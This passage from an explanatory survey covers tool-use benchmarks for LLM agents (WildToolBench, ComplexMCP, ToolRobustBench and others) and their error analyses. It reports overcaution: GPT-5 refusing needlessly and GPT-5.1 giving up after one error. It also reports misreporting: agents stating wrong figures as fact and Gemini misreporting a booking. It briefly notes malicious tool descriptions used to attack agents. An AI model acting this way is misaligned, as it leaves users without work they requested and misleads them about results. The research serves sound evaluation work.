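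### What earlier calls do to the next decision

All 19 models scored higher in Challenge 3, with the earlier calls restored. The average rose from 37.3 to 42.8 per cent, and o1 went from 48.18 to 55.21. Individual gains ranged from 0.9 to 11.6 points.

The calls helped most with omissions, raising the average by 8.5 points, compared with about four for references and for distant context. A likely reason is that an omitted argument often appears in an earlier call, already in the right format. For example, if an agent is asked to "check Las Vegas again" and can see the Chicago call, it only has to change the city.

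Restored calls can still do harm, and the plain-reply tasks show where. All nine general-purpose models in the printed results got better at these tasks once they could see the earlier calls. Eight of the ten models trained specially for tool use got worse. The clearest case is Watt-Tool-8B:

| Watt-Tool-8B, tests right out of 256 | Earlier calls hidden | Earlier calls shown |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 105 | 158 |
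| Plain reply | 236 | 200 |

When its history contained tool calls, the model made more of the calls it should have made, and apparently also more that it should not have.

In the WildToolBench paper, Yu and colleagues attribute this kind of inertia to self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier responses bias its later ones. A model that has just called a tool tends to call another, and one that has just made parallel calls tends to make parallel calls again. Language models generate text by continuing the text so far, so a history full of tool calls makes another call likely, even when the user has only asked for an explanation. Yu and colleagues add that a long conversation draws the model's attention away from the current request.

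They take the term from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who used it more narrowly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In their experiments on long tasks, models made more mistakes when the history contained their own earlier mistakes. Here the history contains only reference answers, so the agent would instead have to be imitating a pattern of correct decisions. That is a different effect and needs its own evidence. The Watt-Tool-8B results provide some, and they also suggest that special training for tool use makes the effect stronger.

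The evidence from switching itself is weaker. Yu and colleagues say that frequent policy switching affects 68 per cent of models, which is consistent with 13 of the 19 models they compared. By their DDD measure, specialised models were the most sensitive to switching. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were less sensitive than their ordinary counterparts, and larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were less sensitive than smaller ones.

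WildToolBench uses a simpler measure, the number of transitions. Accuracy fell as that number rose, in some cases by as much as 30 points. But dialogues with more transitions are also longer, and length alone would explain a good part of the fall. If switching had no effect and every test had the average Challenge 3 accuracy for its length, tests with no transitions would average 47 per cent and tests with three would average 37. If the single-task tests count as having no transitions, the first figure rises to 57, and length accounts for a fall of nearly 20 points. Switching may well reduce accuracy further, but the chart does not separate the two effects.

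### Reasoning, size and special training

Yu and colleagues conclude in the C³-Bench paper that reasoning models generally do better than ordinary models from the same family. In the WildToolBench paper, they make the stronger claim that reasoning models "consistently surpass" the others. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning phase, don't support that claim. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

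| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning (% of tasks right) | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| 1.7B | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| 4B | 49.0 | 53.9 |
| 8B | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| 14B | 54.1 | 53.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| 32B | 52.6 | 50.1 |

Reasoning raised the scores of the four smaller models by three to seven points and slightly lowered those of the three larger ones, though these drops are small enough to be due to chance. The reasoning version of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 scored about 15 points higher than the ordinary version, but the reasoning version of Doubao 1.6 scored eight points lower than its ordinary version.

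A limit on output length may have lowered some reasoning models' scores. When Yu and colleagues ran open models locally through the Hugging Face library, they limited each output to 512 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. They report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 603 tokens per task on average, compared with 111 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. A model that needs 600 tokens may be cut off before it makes its tool call. The limit doesn't apply to models run through a provider's own service, which the papers use where one exists, but it makes the comparison less reliable for models run locally.

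Larger models solve more tasks, but only up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of tasks solved rises from 31 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 45 per cent at 7 billion and 53 per cent at 32 billion, then stays about level at 72 billion. The xLAM-2 models, which Salesforce trained for tool use, also level off, solving 51 per cent at 32 billion and 49 per cent at 70 billion.

Special training can largely make up for a model's small size, at least in short conversations. ToolACE2-8B got 54.6 per cent of all tasks right, almost the same as GPT-4o. Both scored about 72 per cent on the first task of a dialogue, but by the fourth ToolACE2-8B had fallen to 40 per cent and GPT-4o to 46. Watt-Tool-8B fell even further, from 69 to 36 per cent, whereas o1 fell from 70 to 49. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness on Multi-Mission Tool Bench, where specialised models matched strong general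 ones on single tasks but then declined faster.

### Kinds of error, and the case of GPT-5

Between 76 and 99 per cent of each model's errors were in the choice of tool in the first error analysis, which covers 14 models and appears unchanged in both earlier papers. The rest were in the tool's arguments, most often a wrong value. Models almost never invented an argument name.

WildToolBench divides the errors into finer categories, which show that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was cautious and Grok 4 was eager. About 98 of Gemini's 399 errors were refusals, and only 32 involved a wrong tool name or missing information. Grok had 19 refusals and 123 errors involving a wrong tool name or missing information. Caution helps on tasks where the agent needs to ask a question first, on which Gemini scored 52 per cent and Grok 34, but it lowers the score when the agent already has everything it needs to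 act.

GPT-5 is the most surprising result. OpenAI released it in August 2025 as its strongest model, yet it got 49.1 per cent of tasks right, compared with 54.9 for the much older GPT-4o, and completed 15 sessions to GPT-4o's 30. The paper gives errors as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant call | 165 | 67 |
| Refusal | 83 | 25 |
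| Wrong tool name or missing information | 68 | 100 |
| Invented argument | 56 | 46 |
| Call error | 53 | 53 |
| Wrong refusal | 36 | 56 |
| Wrong value for an argument | 34 | 64 |
| Early termination | 19 | 35 |
| Argument of the wrong type | 7 | 16 |
| All errors | 521 | 462 |

GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o with tool names, argument values and types, but it scored lower because it made more redundant calls and refused more often. The redundant calls alone would be enough to explain the lower score. If GPT-5 had made as few of them as GPT-4o, and no other errors in their place, it would have scored about 59 per cent.

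These results could mean that GPT-5 really is a worse assistant on everyday requests, because it looks up things it doesn't need and holds back when it should act. Redundant calls waste time and money, and repeating a call that books or deletes something can do real damage. Unnecessary questions also leave the user worse off. In *ComplexMCP*, GPT-5.1 often gave up early, which hints at the same tendency.

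But some of the behaviour marked wrong may be reasonable. Under path matching, a harmless extra lookup lowers the score as much as a wrong booking. Some responses counted as refusals could be sensible questions, like o1's question about the region for the pilot's weather alerts.

GPT-5's scores by task position suggest this. It trails GPT-4o by more than ten points on the first task of a dialogue, when there is no earlier conversation to search or decision to imitate, but by less than one point on the third. If GPT-5 were bad at what the benchmark was built to test, the gap should be smallest on the first task.

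Results elsewhere are mixed but mostly favour GPT-5. In scores that Yu and colleagues compiled from several sources, GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-5 on versions 2 and 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard, but GPT-5 is ahead on version 4 and on τ-bench. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, GPT-5 scores 96.7 per cent and GPT-4o scores 25.1. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on much longer tasks in *MCPMark* and found that GPT-5 completed 52.56 per cent on the first attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 each completed less than 30 per cent. On WildToolBench, however, both of those models beat GPT-5 by about seven points.

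The answer key probably accounts for much of GPT-5's low score, though the refusals are harder to dismiss than the redundant calls. Yu and colleagues have put the models' runs online with a label for every step, so anyone could investigate further by reading the 165 redundant calls and counting how many could have done harm.

### Scores from the benchmark's own makers

Tencent's own models have the highest scores on these tasks. Tencent's *Hunyuan A13B Instruct*, the page that accompanies one of its open models, lists C³-Bench scores of 63.5 per cent for that model, 58.8 for o1, 55.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 51.7 for Qwen3-A22B. The figures for o1 and R1 match their WildToolBench scores on all 1,024 tasks, so the page's scores aren't directly comparable with those in the C³-Bench paper, which cover 768 tests. For its smaller models, Tencent reports 45.3 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters, 54.6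 at 1.8 billion, 64.3 at 4 billion and 68.5 at 7 billion. The 7-billion model scores more than seven points higher than the best of the 57 models in WildToolBench.

A model of this size is unlikely to be a better agent than o1 in general. Tencent itself reports τ-bench scores of 35.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.4 per cent for o1. Hunyuan models drafted the test dialogues, so a model from the same family may follow similar conventions, such as when to infer a missing argument and when to ask for it. Tencent may also have trained its models on data from the same generation framework, which would teach them those conventions directly. Either way, a model could gain many points by matching the conventions in this answer key, and the gain would not carry over to a test with different rules.

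## ComplexMCP: tools that depend on each other's effects

*ComplexMCP*, which researchers from Alibaba and Zhejiang University presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts the agent in a set of simulated applications. Tool calls can change an application's state, unlike calls in C³-Bench, which only return stored results. A call may therefore have a state dependency, meaning that it works only if earlier calls have left the application in the right state.

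The benchmark has 315 tools. More than 150 of them are interdependent and belong to seven applications: messaging, shopping, flights, share trading, weather, news and a small operating system that keeps the time. The others, such as calculators and unit converters, store nothing between calls. The agent calls all of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) describes MCP as a standard interface between AI applications and external tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

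Dependencies are common in large collections of tools. *ParaAgent* (2026) had several language models vote on pairs of tools from a library of 50,011. The models found 43,087 cases in which one tool needs a value or state that another produces. They judged the pairs without running the tools, so the count is only a rough estimate.

### Sending one message

Suppose the user asks the agent to tell a contact that a meeting has moved. The tool for sending messages takes two arguments, the recipient's identifier and the text. In a difficult case, the agent has to do up to four other things first:

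- look up the identifier from the contact's name, or search for similar names if the exact one returns nothing
- check whether the user has blocked the contact, and lift the block if so
- request extra access rights
- speed up the connection, if the network is causing errors

Only the lookup supplies an argument for the final call. The other steps change the application's state so that the message can be sent. Yu and colleagues call this kind of dependency logical. In the published tool list, the sending tool's entry mentions the identifier but none of the other steps.

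The agent also can't tell from the request which steps it needs, because the steps depend on the current state. In an easy case, GPT-4o marked a contact's messages as read with two calls, one to look up the identifier and one to mark the messages.

Some dependencies show up only when a call fails. In the trading application, the user has to enter a password before each share order. In one run, the application refused Gemini 3 Flash's first three sales and prompted for the password each time. Before the fourth order, the model requested the password without waiting for a refusal. The reference solution for the same task never requests the password in advance and is refused all four times.

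### The seed and the score

Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes every apparently random choice in the simulation. The seed selects contacts, messages, share prices and other records from a large pool of invented ones, and determines which calls fail temporarily. Researchers can repeat a run under identical conditions by reusing its seed. If the seed changes, a contact may be missing or blocked by the user, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence of calls. Some of the resulting data is unrealistic, such as one run's forecast of snow in Singapore at 26.1 degrees.

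ComplexMCP uses end-state scoring, but gives more detail than a pass or a fail. The scorer compares three versions of the applications' data: the state at the start, the correct final state and the state the agent left behind. It ignores entries such as timestamps, which can differ without being wrong. It then counts

- T, the entries that had to change,
- M, those of them that the agent changed to the correct value, and
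- M_b, the entries that should have stayed the same but did not.

The completion rate is R_c = M / T and the misbehaving rate is R_b = M_b / T. An agent passes only if R_c is 1 and R_b is 0.

In an invented example, a user asks for a 3-euro bag of grapes. The cart still contains a 1-euro banana from an earlier session, and the checkout tool buys everything in the cart. According to the answer key, the agent should remove the banana first, but it just adds the grapes and pays.

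| Entry | Start | Correct result | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 50 | 47 | 46 |
| Grapes in stock | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Grapes in purchase history | no | yes | yes |
| Banana in cart | yes | no | no |
| Bananas in stock | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Banana in purchase history | no | no | yes |

The first four entries had to change, and the agent got three of them right, so its completion rate is 3/4, or 75 per cent. It also changed two entries that should have stayed the same, so its misbehaving rate is 2/4, or 50 per cent. The wrong balance lowers only the completion rate, because the balance had to change anyway. The misbehaving rate can exceed 100 per cent, since an agent that had to change one entry and wrongly changed ten others would have a rate of 1,000 per cent.

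### 26 tasks out of 47

The researchers wrote 47 tasks by hand and ran 16 models on each of them three times. The instructions never name a tool, and the hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools and more than 60 calls. The results below are averages over the three runs:

| | Success (%) | Completion rate (%) | Misbehaving rate (%) | Valid calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.61 | 97.73 | 0.81 | 10.1 |
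| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.31 | 85.79 | 4.39 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.67 | 81.22 | 7.44 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.84 | 75.48 | 7.43 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.14 | 24.63 | 1.42 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.51 | 25.60 | 14.88 | 18.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, passing 26 tasks in each run. A single wrong entry is enough to fail a task, and the model made most of the required changes in many of the tasks it failed.

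The benchmark has only 47 tasks, so each one changes a model's success rate by about two percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini 3 Flash's true success rate runs from roughly 41 to 69 per cent. This makes the order of the leading models uncertain, but the gap between them and the human volunteers is too large to be chance. The volunteers called the same tools as the models from a command line, with the same documentation and one attempt per task. But there were only three of them, and all had extensive experience with language-model agents, so ordinary office workers might have done worse.

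GPT-5.1 had the lowest misbehaving rate of all the models, but it also made by far the fewest calls. An agent that barely acts can do little damage, so the misbehaving rate means little without the completion rate.

### Giving up after one error

One of GPT-5.1's failures came on a very short task, to like the latest post by a contact named Jeremy Guzman. The model looked up Guzman's identifier, found the post and tried to like it, but the application reported a network issue and added "please try again". GPT-5.1 told the user about the issue and said it couldn't complete the action, without trying again. In the reference solution, the agent uses a dedicated tool to speed up the connection and then repeats the call successfully.

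The researchers call this "strategic defeatism" and say it is especially common in GPT-5.1. The call counts support this, since the volunteers made about four times as many valid calls per task. But the model's weakness may be less general than its ComplexMCP score suggests. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark run by the model-testing and training-data company Scale AI, tasks need three to six calls. GPT-5.1 passes 50.1 per cent of them and Gemini 3 Flash 62.0 per cent, a gap of 12 points compared with 36 on ComplexMCP.

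Stopping early is common on MCP-Atlas too. Scale AI found that, on average, 36 per cent of failures came from runs in which the model called no tools, and another 26 per cent from runs in which it did only part of the task.

### Assuming that nothing was there before

ComplexMCP reports that the most widespread failure is a "clean-slate" bias, in which the agent acts as if every application started out empty. In the run with the trading password, for example, Gemini 3 Flash also had to book the user, Bobby Shaw, a cheap flight from Zurich to Warsaw after selling the shares. The flight application listed one passenger, Carl Lee, and the model booked the seat for Carl. It had read Bobby's name a few calls earlier, when the messaging application confirmed that a message had gone to Bobby's own account.

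Gemini also didn't check for existing bookings. The account already contained an unpaid booking for Carl on a $940 flight, and the checkout tool pays for everything pending. Gemini therefore probably bought two tickets for Carl and none for Bobby, although it reported only one seat, for $930. It still made 69 of the 74 required changes, a completion rate of 93 per cent.

The reference solution for this task is debatable as well, because it deletes Carl's unpaid booking. Bobby never requested that deletion and might not have wanted it. A careful assistant would have asked first, but ComplexMCP gives the agent a single instruction and no simulated user to question.

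*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of six models, provides further evidence that agents leave out necessary calls. Omitted calls accounted for more than half of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, while calls in the wrong order accounted for at most 4.4 per cent of any model's failures. The researchers conclude that sequential reasoning is "a solved problem". This seems to conflict with the 28.7-point loss that Yu and colleagues attribute to tool dependencies in C³-Bench, but the two tests classify the same mistake differently. If an agent skips a prerequisite and makes the next call, *GuardianAgentBench* can count an omission, while path matching in C³-Bench fails the run because the next call came too early. Under either classification, the agent has mishandled a dependency, even if the calls it did make were in a sensible order.

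### Too many tools, or too few

The third failure in the ComplexMCP study is a loss of focus when the agent has too many tools to choose from. The researchers gave four models the tools they needed and added more and more irrelevant ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 performed clearly worse once they had more than 300 tools, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance.

Other evidence is mixed, and long tool lists evidently don't affect all strong models equally. In *MCPVerse* (2025), most models did worse as the number of tools grew, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with a large set than in a simpler version of the test. In *GuardianAgentBench*, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did steadily worse as its tool set grew.

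However, including every tool description uses a lot of tokens with any model. ComplexMCP's descriptions take up about 30,000 tokens. In a task with 11 rounds of tool calls, the model reads them 12 times, for a total of about 360,000 tokens. Many developers therefore use retrieval, which searches the collection for relevant tools and shows the agent only those. A common method converts the request and each tool description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the tools whose lists are closest to the request's.

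The researchers tried this with two models. They also tested a version in which the agent starts with only a search tool and can look for other tools at any time.

| Tools available to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash (% success) | Claude Opus 4 (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.31 | 41.84 |
| The 30 most similar to the request | 13.47 | 11.34 |
| The 60 most similar | 27.65 | 24.82 |
| Whatever the agent searches for | 36.88 | 25.52 |

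Retrieval fails here because the description of a prerequisite tool often has little in common with the request. A request to like a post resembles the descriptions of tools for finding and liking posts, but not the description of a tool for speeding up the network. Gemini 3 Flash made 6.5 invalid calls per task when given the 30 tools most similar to the request, compared with 0.7 when given every tool. It kept attempting actions without the tools those actions required. Repeated searching helps because the agent can react to an error, but it still has to guess that a suitable tool exists.

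The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. A task that needs more than 30 tools is impossible with 30, however good the search is. The experiment also used a small, fairly old model to measure similarity.

### Learning prerequisites by running the tools

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBRA*, on three other benchmarks, that a newer similarity model doesn't solve the problem. For a request to move an alarm, their search ranked the tool for changing alarms first, but the login tool that the agent has to call beforehand came 28th. For a chemistry request, it ranked the right calculation first, but the format converter that the calculation depends on came 169th. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) calls this pattern "partial retrieval", in which a search finds the obvious skill but misses the helpers that skill needs.

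LIBRA tries to find such prerequisites before any user makes a request. A language model drafts example calls for each tool and notes which of that tool's outputs other tools could use. The system then runs pairs of tools in an isolated copy of the software. To test whether a tool needs a value that another tool returns, it calls the tool with the real value and then with a made-up one, and records a dependency if only the real value works. To test for a state dependency, it makes the same call before and after running the other tool, and records a dependency if the call succeeds only afterwards.

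When a request arrives, LIBRA finds the tools most similar to it, follows the recorded dependencies back one step and moves the prerequisites up the ranking. A prerequisite's new score is the average of its similarity score and those of the tools that need it, unless its original score was already higher. For example, if the alarm tool scored 0.9 and needs the login tool, which scored 0.6, the login tool would rise to 0.75.

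On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications, LIBRA raised the share of required tools that appeared among the first 15 results from 28.7 to 40.7 per cent. It recovered only 18 per cent of the 860 required tools that the ordinary search had missed. In 65 per cent of cases it had recorded no dependency to follow. One reason is that some dependencies appear only in particular states. To text a friend, an agent must first find the friend's number in the contacts, but LIBRA's trial search returned no number, so it couldn't learn that the two tools belong together. Li and colleagues measured only which tools the search found, not whether agents completed more tasks with them.

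Dependencies between tools also create a security weakness. Agents usually learn about these dependencies from descriptions that the tools' developers write, so a malicious developer can present a tool as a necessary step before or after a popular one. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS 2026) found that 75 per cent of 66 real tools were vulnerable to such attacks.

### Newer models

The companies behind the leading models in the ComplexMCP study have since released much stronger ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.2 per cent on MCP-Atlas and Muse Spark 1.1 scores 88.1, compared with 62.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. But MCP-Atlas is an easier test of dependencies, because the agent sees only 10 to 25 tools per task and later actions depend on earlier results in only about a third of the tasks.

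*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from the automation company Zapier, is closer to ComplexMCP. It gives agents business tasks that span several simulated applications, such as an inbox, a calendar and a customer database. The agents have to find the right functions themselves and deal with irrelevant and misleading records. Like ComplexMCP, it scores agents on the final state of the applications.

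In April 2026, the best models scored below 10 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 41.4 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 31.4 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Later in the year, the best scores on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranged from 43 per cent in human resources to 68 per cent in operations. Different models lead in different areas, so no single model achieved all of these scores. The tasks also include written business rules, so the scores don't measure only how well models handle tool dependencies.

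Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs 657 private tasks from the same benchmark but gives partial credit. Its score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of the rules against harmful actions. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6 per cent. On the company's later leaderboard, *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94 per cent of the objectives but scores 77.8, so it loses more by breaking rules than by leaving work unfinished. The models with the fewest violations are small, older ones such as Gemma 3 12B, presumably because, like GPT-5.1 on ComplexMCP, they do too little to cause damage.

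## When a tool call fails: errors that spread to later steps

A baker asks an agent to make sure there is enough flour for next week, when the bakery will need 60 bags. The agent calls a stock tool, which returns 40. It uses a calculator to subtract 40 from 60 and orders 20 bags from the supplier. "I've ordered 20 bags," it reports, "so you have enough flour for next week." But the stock figure was several days old and only 4 bags were left, so the baker will have 24 bags, 36 too few.

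The agent did the sum correctly and the order went through. The mistake spread because each call used the result of the previous one as an argument. If the baker had only asked how much flour was left, the same fault would have led to a wrong answer but not a wrong order.

If the stock tool had timed out instead, the fault would have been visible, because the agent would have received an error message. A silent fault produces a normal-looking result that is wrong or incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. Silent faults are a form of hidden information, because the agent needs to know that the result is faulty but nothing in the conversation indicates this. Another tool call might reveal the problem, but the agent has no obvious reason to make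 one.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often a single wrong value reaches the final answer. Seven models did the same tasks twice. In one run, Gurram replaced an argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Where the altered run produced no error messages, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. The agents could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and repeated the call, but they rarely did.

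The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, so newer agents may recover more often. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardly ever executed a tool call in this set-up, so there was usually nothing to corrupt, and about 95 per cent of its outcomes were wrong in both conditions.

### Disturbing one part of a call at a time

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested which part of a tool call is the most fragile. They used 16 simulated tools that always return the same result for the same arguments. In one task, the user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro. The agent should call the route tool, which returns 9 kilometres and 22 minutes, and not a similar tool that only estimates travel times. The researchers disturbed tasks like this at four points:

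- **Tool interface.** They gave tools unfamiliar names, made descriptions vaguer or made similar tools harder to tell apart.
- **User's request.** They made the wording less direct, left out details, or added distractions and contradictions.
- **Tool output.** They renamed or removed fields, inserted wrong or outdated values, or added competing results.
- **Runtime environment.** They simulated time-outs, conflicting attempts and unclear error messages.

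There were 14 kinds of disturbance, each in three strengths. Seven models each did 2,016 disturbed tasks and 192 clean ones, which gives 15,456 results in total. Averaged over the models, the success rates were:

| What was disturbed | Clean (%) | Light (%) | Medium (%) | Heavy (%) | Average when disturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 99.4 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 91.8 |
| User's request | 98.8 | 95.8 | 86.6 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
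| Runtime environment | 97.9 | 95.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 | 68.8 |
| Tool output | 95.5 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 21.6 | 45.5 |

The models solved 97.9 per cent of the clean tasks overall, but fewer than half of those with disturbed output. Even light changes to the output lowered success by about a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate with disturbed output, at 56.8 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest, at 31.9 per cent, but it had also solved only 75 per cent of the clean tasks in that group.

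Some of this drop is of little use for judging robustness, because even a competent agent could not have solved every task. The hardest disturbance removed evidence from the output, and the models succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of these cases. When a human annotator checked 20 heavily disturbed examples, the original answer was at least partly recoverable in only seven. Scoring still requires that answer, so an agent that correctly reports missing data also fails. Zheng and colleagues note that another benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, uses only disturbances that leave the task solvable. Even without the missing-evidence cases, success with disturbed output would be about 56 per cent, still the lowest of the four.

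### Tracing a failure back to its source

An error that shows up at the end of a tool call may have started earlier. For example, if the route tool has an unfamiliar name, the agent may choose the travel-time tool instead and fill in arguments to suit it. The arguments are wrong for the route tool because the agent chose the wrong tool.

Zheng and colleagues divide a tool call into four stages: choosing a tool, understanding its description and format, filling in the arguments, and handling the result. A program checks for errors in a fixed order, starting with whether the agent made a call at all. If a mistake at an earlier stage could explain the error it finds, the program attributes the failure to the earliest such stage.

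The source of the failure differed from the final error in 63.8 per cent of failures with a disturbed runtime environment, 35.2 per cent with a disturbed interface, 10.8 per cent with a disturbed request and only 0.3 per cent with disturbed output. When the output was disturbed, the agent had usually made the right call and then drawn the wrong answer from the result.

To test the method, the researchers took 98 failures and checked whether correcting the stage identified as the source would have made the task succeed. It would have in 71 cases. In 48 of these, the agent had made only one error, so the correction was bound to work. The 28 failures in which one error had led to others are better evidence, and the correction would have fixed 23 of them. It would have fixed none of the runtime failures, so the 63.8 per cent figure is the least certain.

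Knowing where an error began can keep developers from fixing the wrong thing. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step about arguments, its score on tasks with disturbed requests stayed at 21 of 30, because many of its argument errors began with choosing the wrong tool.

On ToolRobustBench, the models succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time when they faced two medium disturbances at once, compared with 62.1 per cent when they faced only the harder of the two. But each task needs only one tool call, so the benchmark doesn't show how an error spreads from one call to the next.

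### Faults that agents notice and faults they miss

In October 2026, Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Most runs included one fault: a time-out, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a returned value altered without warning. A language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

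| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem (%) |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3 |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8 |
| A correct result | 26.8 |

The three visible faults require different responses, but agents noticed them at almost the same rate, between 91.2 and 91.6 per cent. This suggests that agents react mainly to the error message. They noticed silent faults much less often, and some of those detections may have been right by chance, because agents also reported faults in 26.8 per cent of correct results.

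Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the environment. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. After a silent fault, the rate was 60.4 per cent. Only a missing tool made a clear difference, lowering the rate to 39.9 per cent. But this comparison doesn't detect wrong information in the agent's reply, because a false number in a message to the user doesn't change the environment.

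Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and graded the answers from 2,100 runs in which they had planned a fault. When a tool was set to return incomplete or degraded data, 38.3 per cent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. When the system refused permission, 15.3 per cent of runs ended that way, and in 78.1 per cent the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

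In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but the agent got its number the way the baker's agent did, by doing a correct sum with bad data.

They also tried a monitor, a stronger model that looks for mistakes after an error has appeared. Before the agent answers, a program checks whether the figures appear in the tools' output and recalculates totals. This lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent, but with incomplete or degraded data it fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The flour order would also pass a check like this, because the stock tool did return 40 and 60 minus 40 is 20.

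Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools return the source and age of their data. If the stock tool had returned the date of the count along with the number, the baker's agent would have had a reason to check.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. But Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. One possible explanation is that reasoning models sometimes detect a fault without mentioning it in their message, which Kraishan's method counts as a miss. The reasoning models also changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often.

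### Retry, switch or stop

An agent that notices a fault can retry the call, switch to another tool or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends on whether the fault will go away. In a test with random faults, an agent that always retries may succeed by luck, while one that chooses sensibly may fail.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the right choice in advance. In a retry episode, the original tool can still do the job. In a switch episode, the environment blocks one tool throughout, but another can supply the same information, for example by looking up a product by name instead of by number. In a stop episode, the environment blocks every route to a solution, so the agent should hand the task to a person.

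Calls to tools that aren't blocked can also fail at random. Each call has a 40 per cent chance of a fault, with at most five faults per episode and two in a row on the same tool. The researchers chose this high rate as a stress test, not as an estimate of how often real tools fail. Six of the nine kinds of fault are visible and three are silent.

They tested seven models on ten groups of tasks. In 69 of the 70 combinations, faults lowered the success rate, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was a small rise on a group of only 50 tasks, well within chance. The table shows the results for 473 shop-service tasks and 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard:

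| Model | Shop, no faults (%) | Shop, faults (%) | Berkeley, no faults (%) | Berkeley, faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 49.1 | 39.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 43.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 81.5 | 54.5 |

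On the shop tasks, the models scored within seven points of each other without faults but 36 points apart with them. A developer who compared only the fault-free scores would have little reason to prefer MiniMax-M2.5 to Qwen3-4B.

Agents sometimes failed because they gave up too soon, as GPT-5.1 did in ComplexMCP. In one example, Qwen3-4B's first call, a search for the customer by name and postcode, returned a garbled response. The agent immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have searched by email address.

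Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds recovery information to the model's instructions: a list of alternative tools, rules such as retrying at least once, and the chance of completing the task after each kind of error, estimated from earlier runs. For example, if an estimate starts with one notional success and one notional failure, and 14 of 20 real episodes succeed after a time-out, it becomes (1 + 14) / (2 + 20), or 68 per cent.

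The other remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on episodes with faults and receives a reward based on how well it completes the task. The researchers tested both remedies with Qwen3-4B on 402 shop tasks that they had not used for training:

| Qwen3-4B | No faults (%) | Faults (%) | Faults, with extra alternative tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
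| With recovery information | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| With training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| With both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

With the original tools, recovery information added 16.8 points and training added 6.3. Together, they added 20.7, but the model still did much worse than it did without faults.

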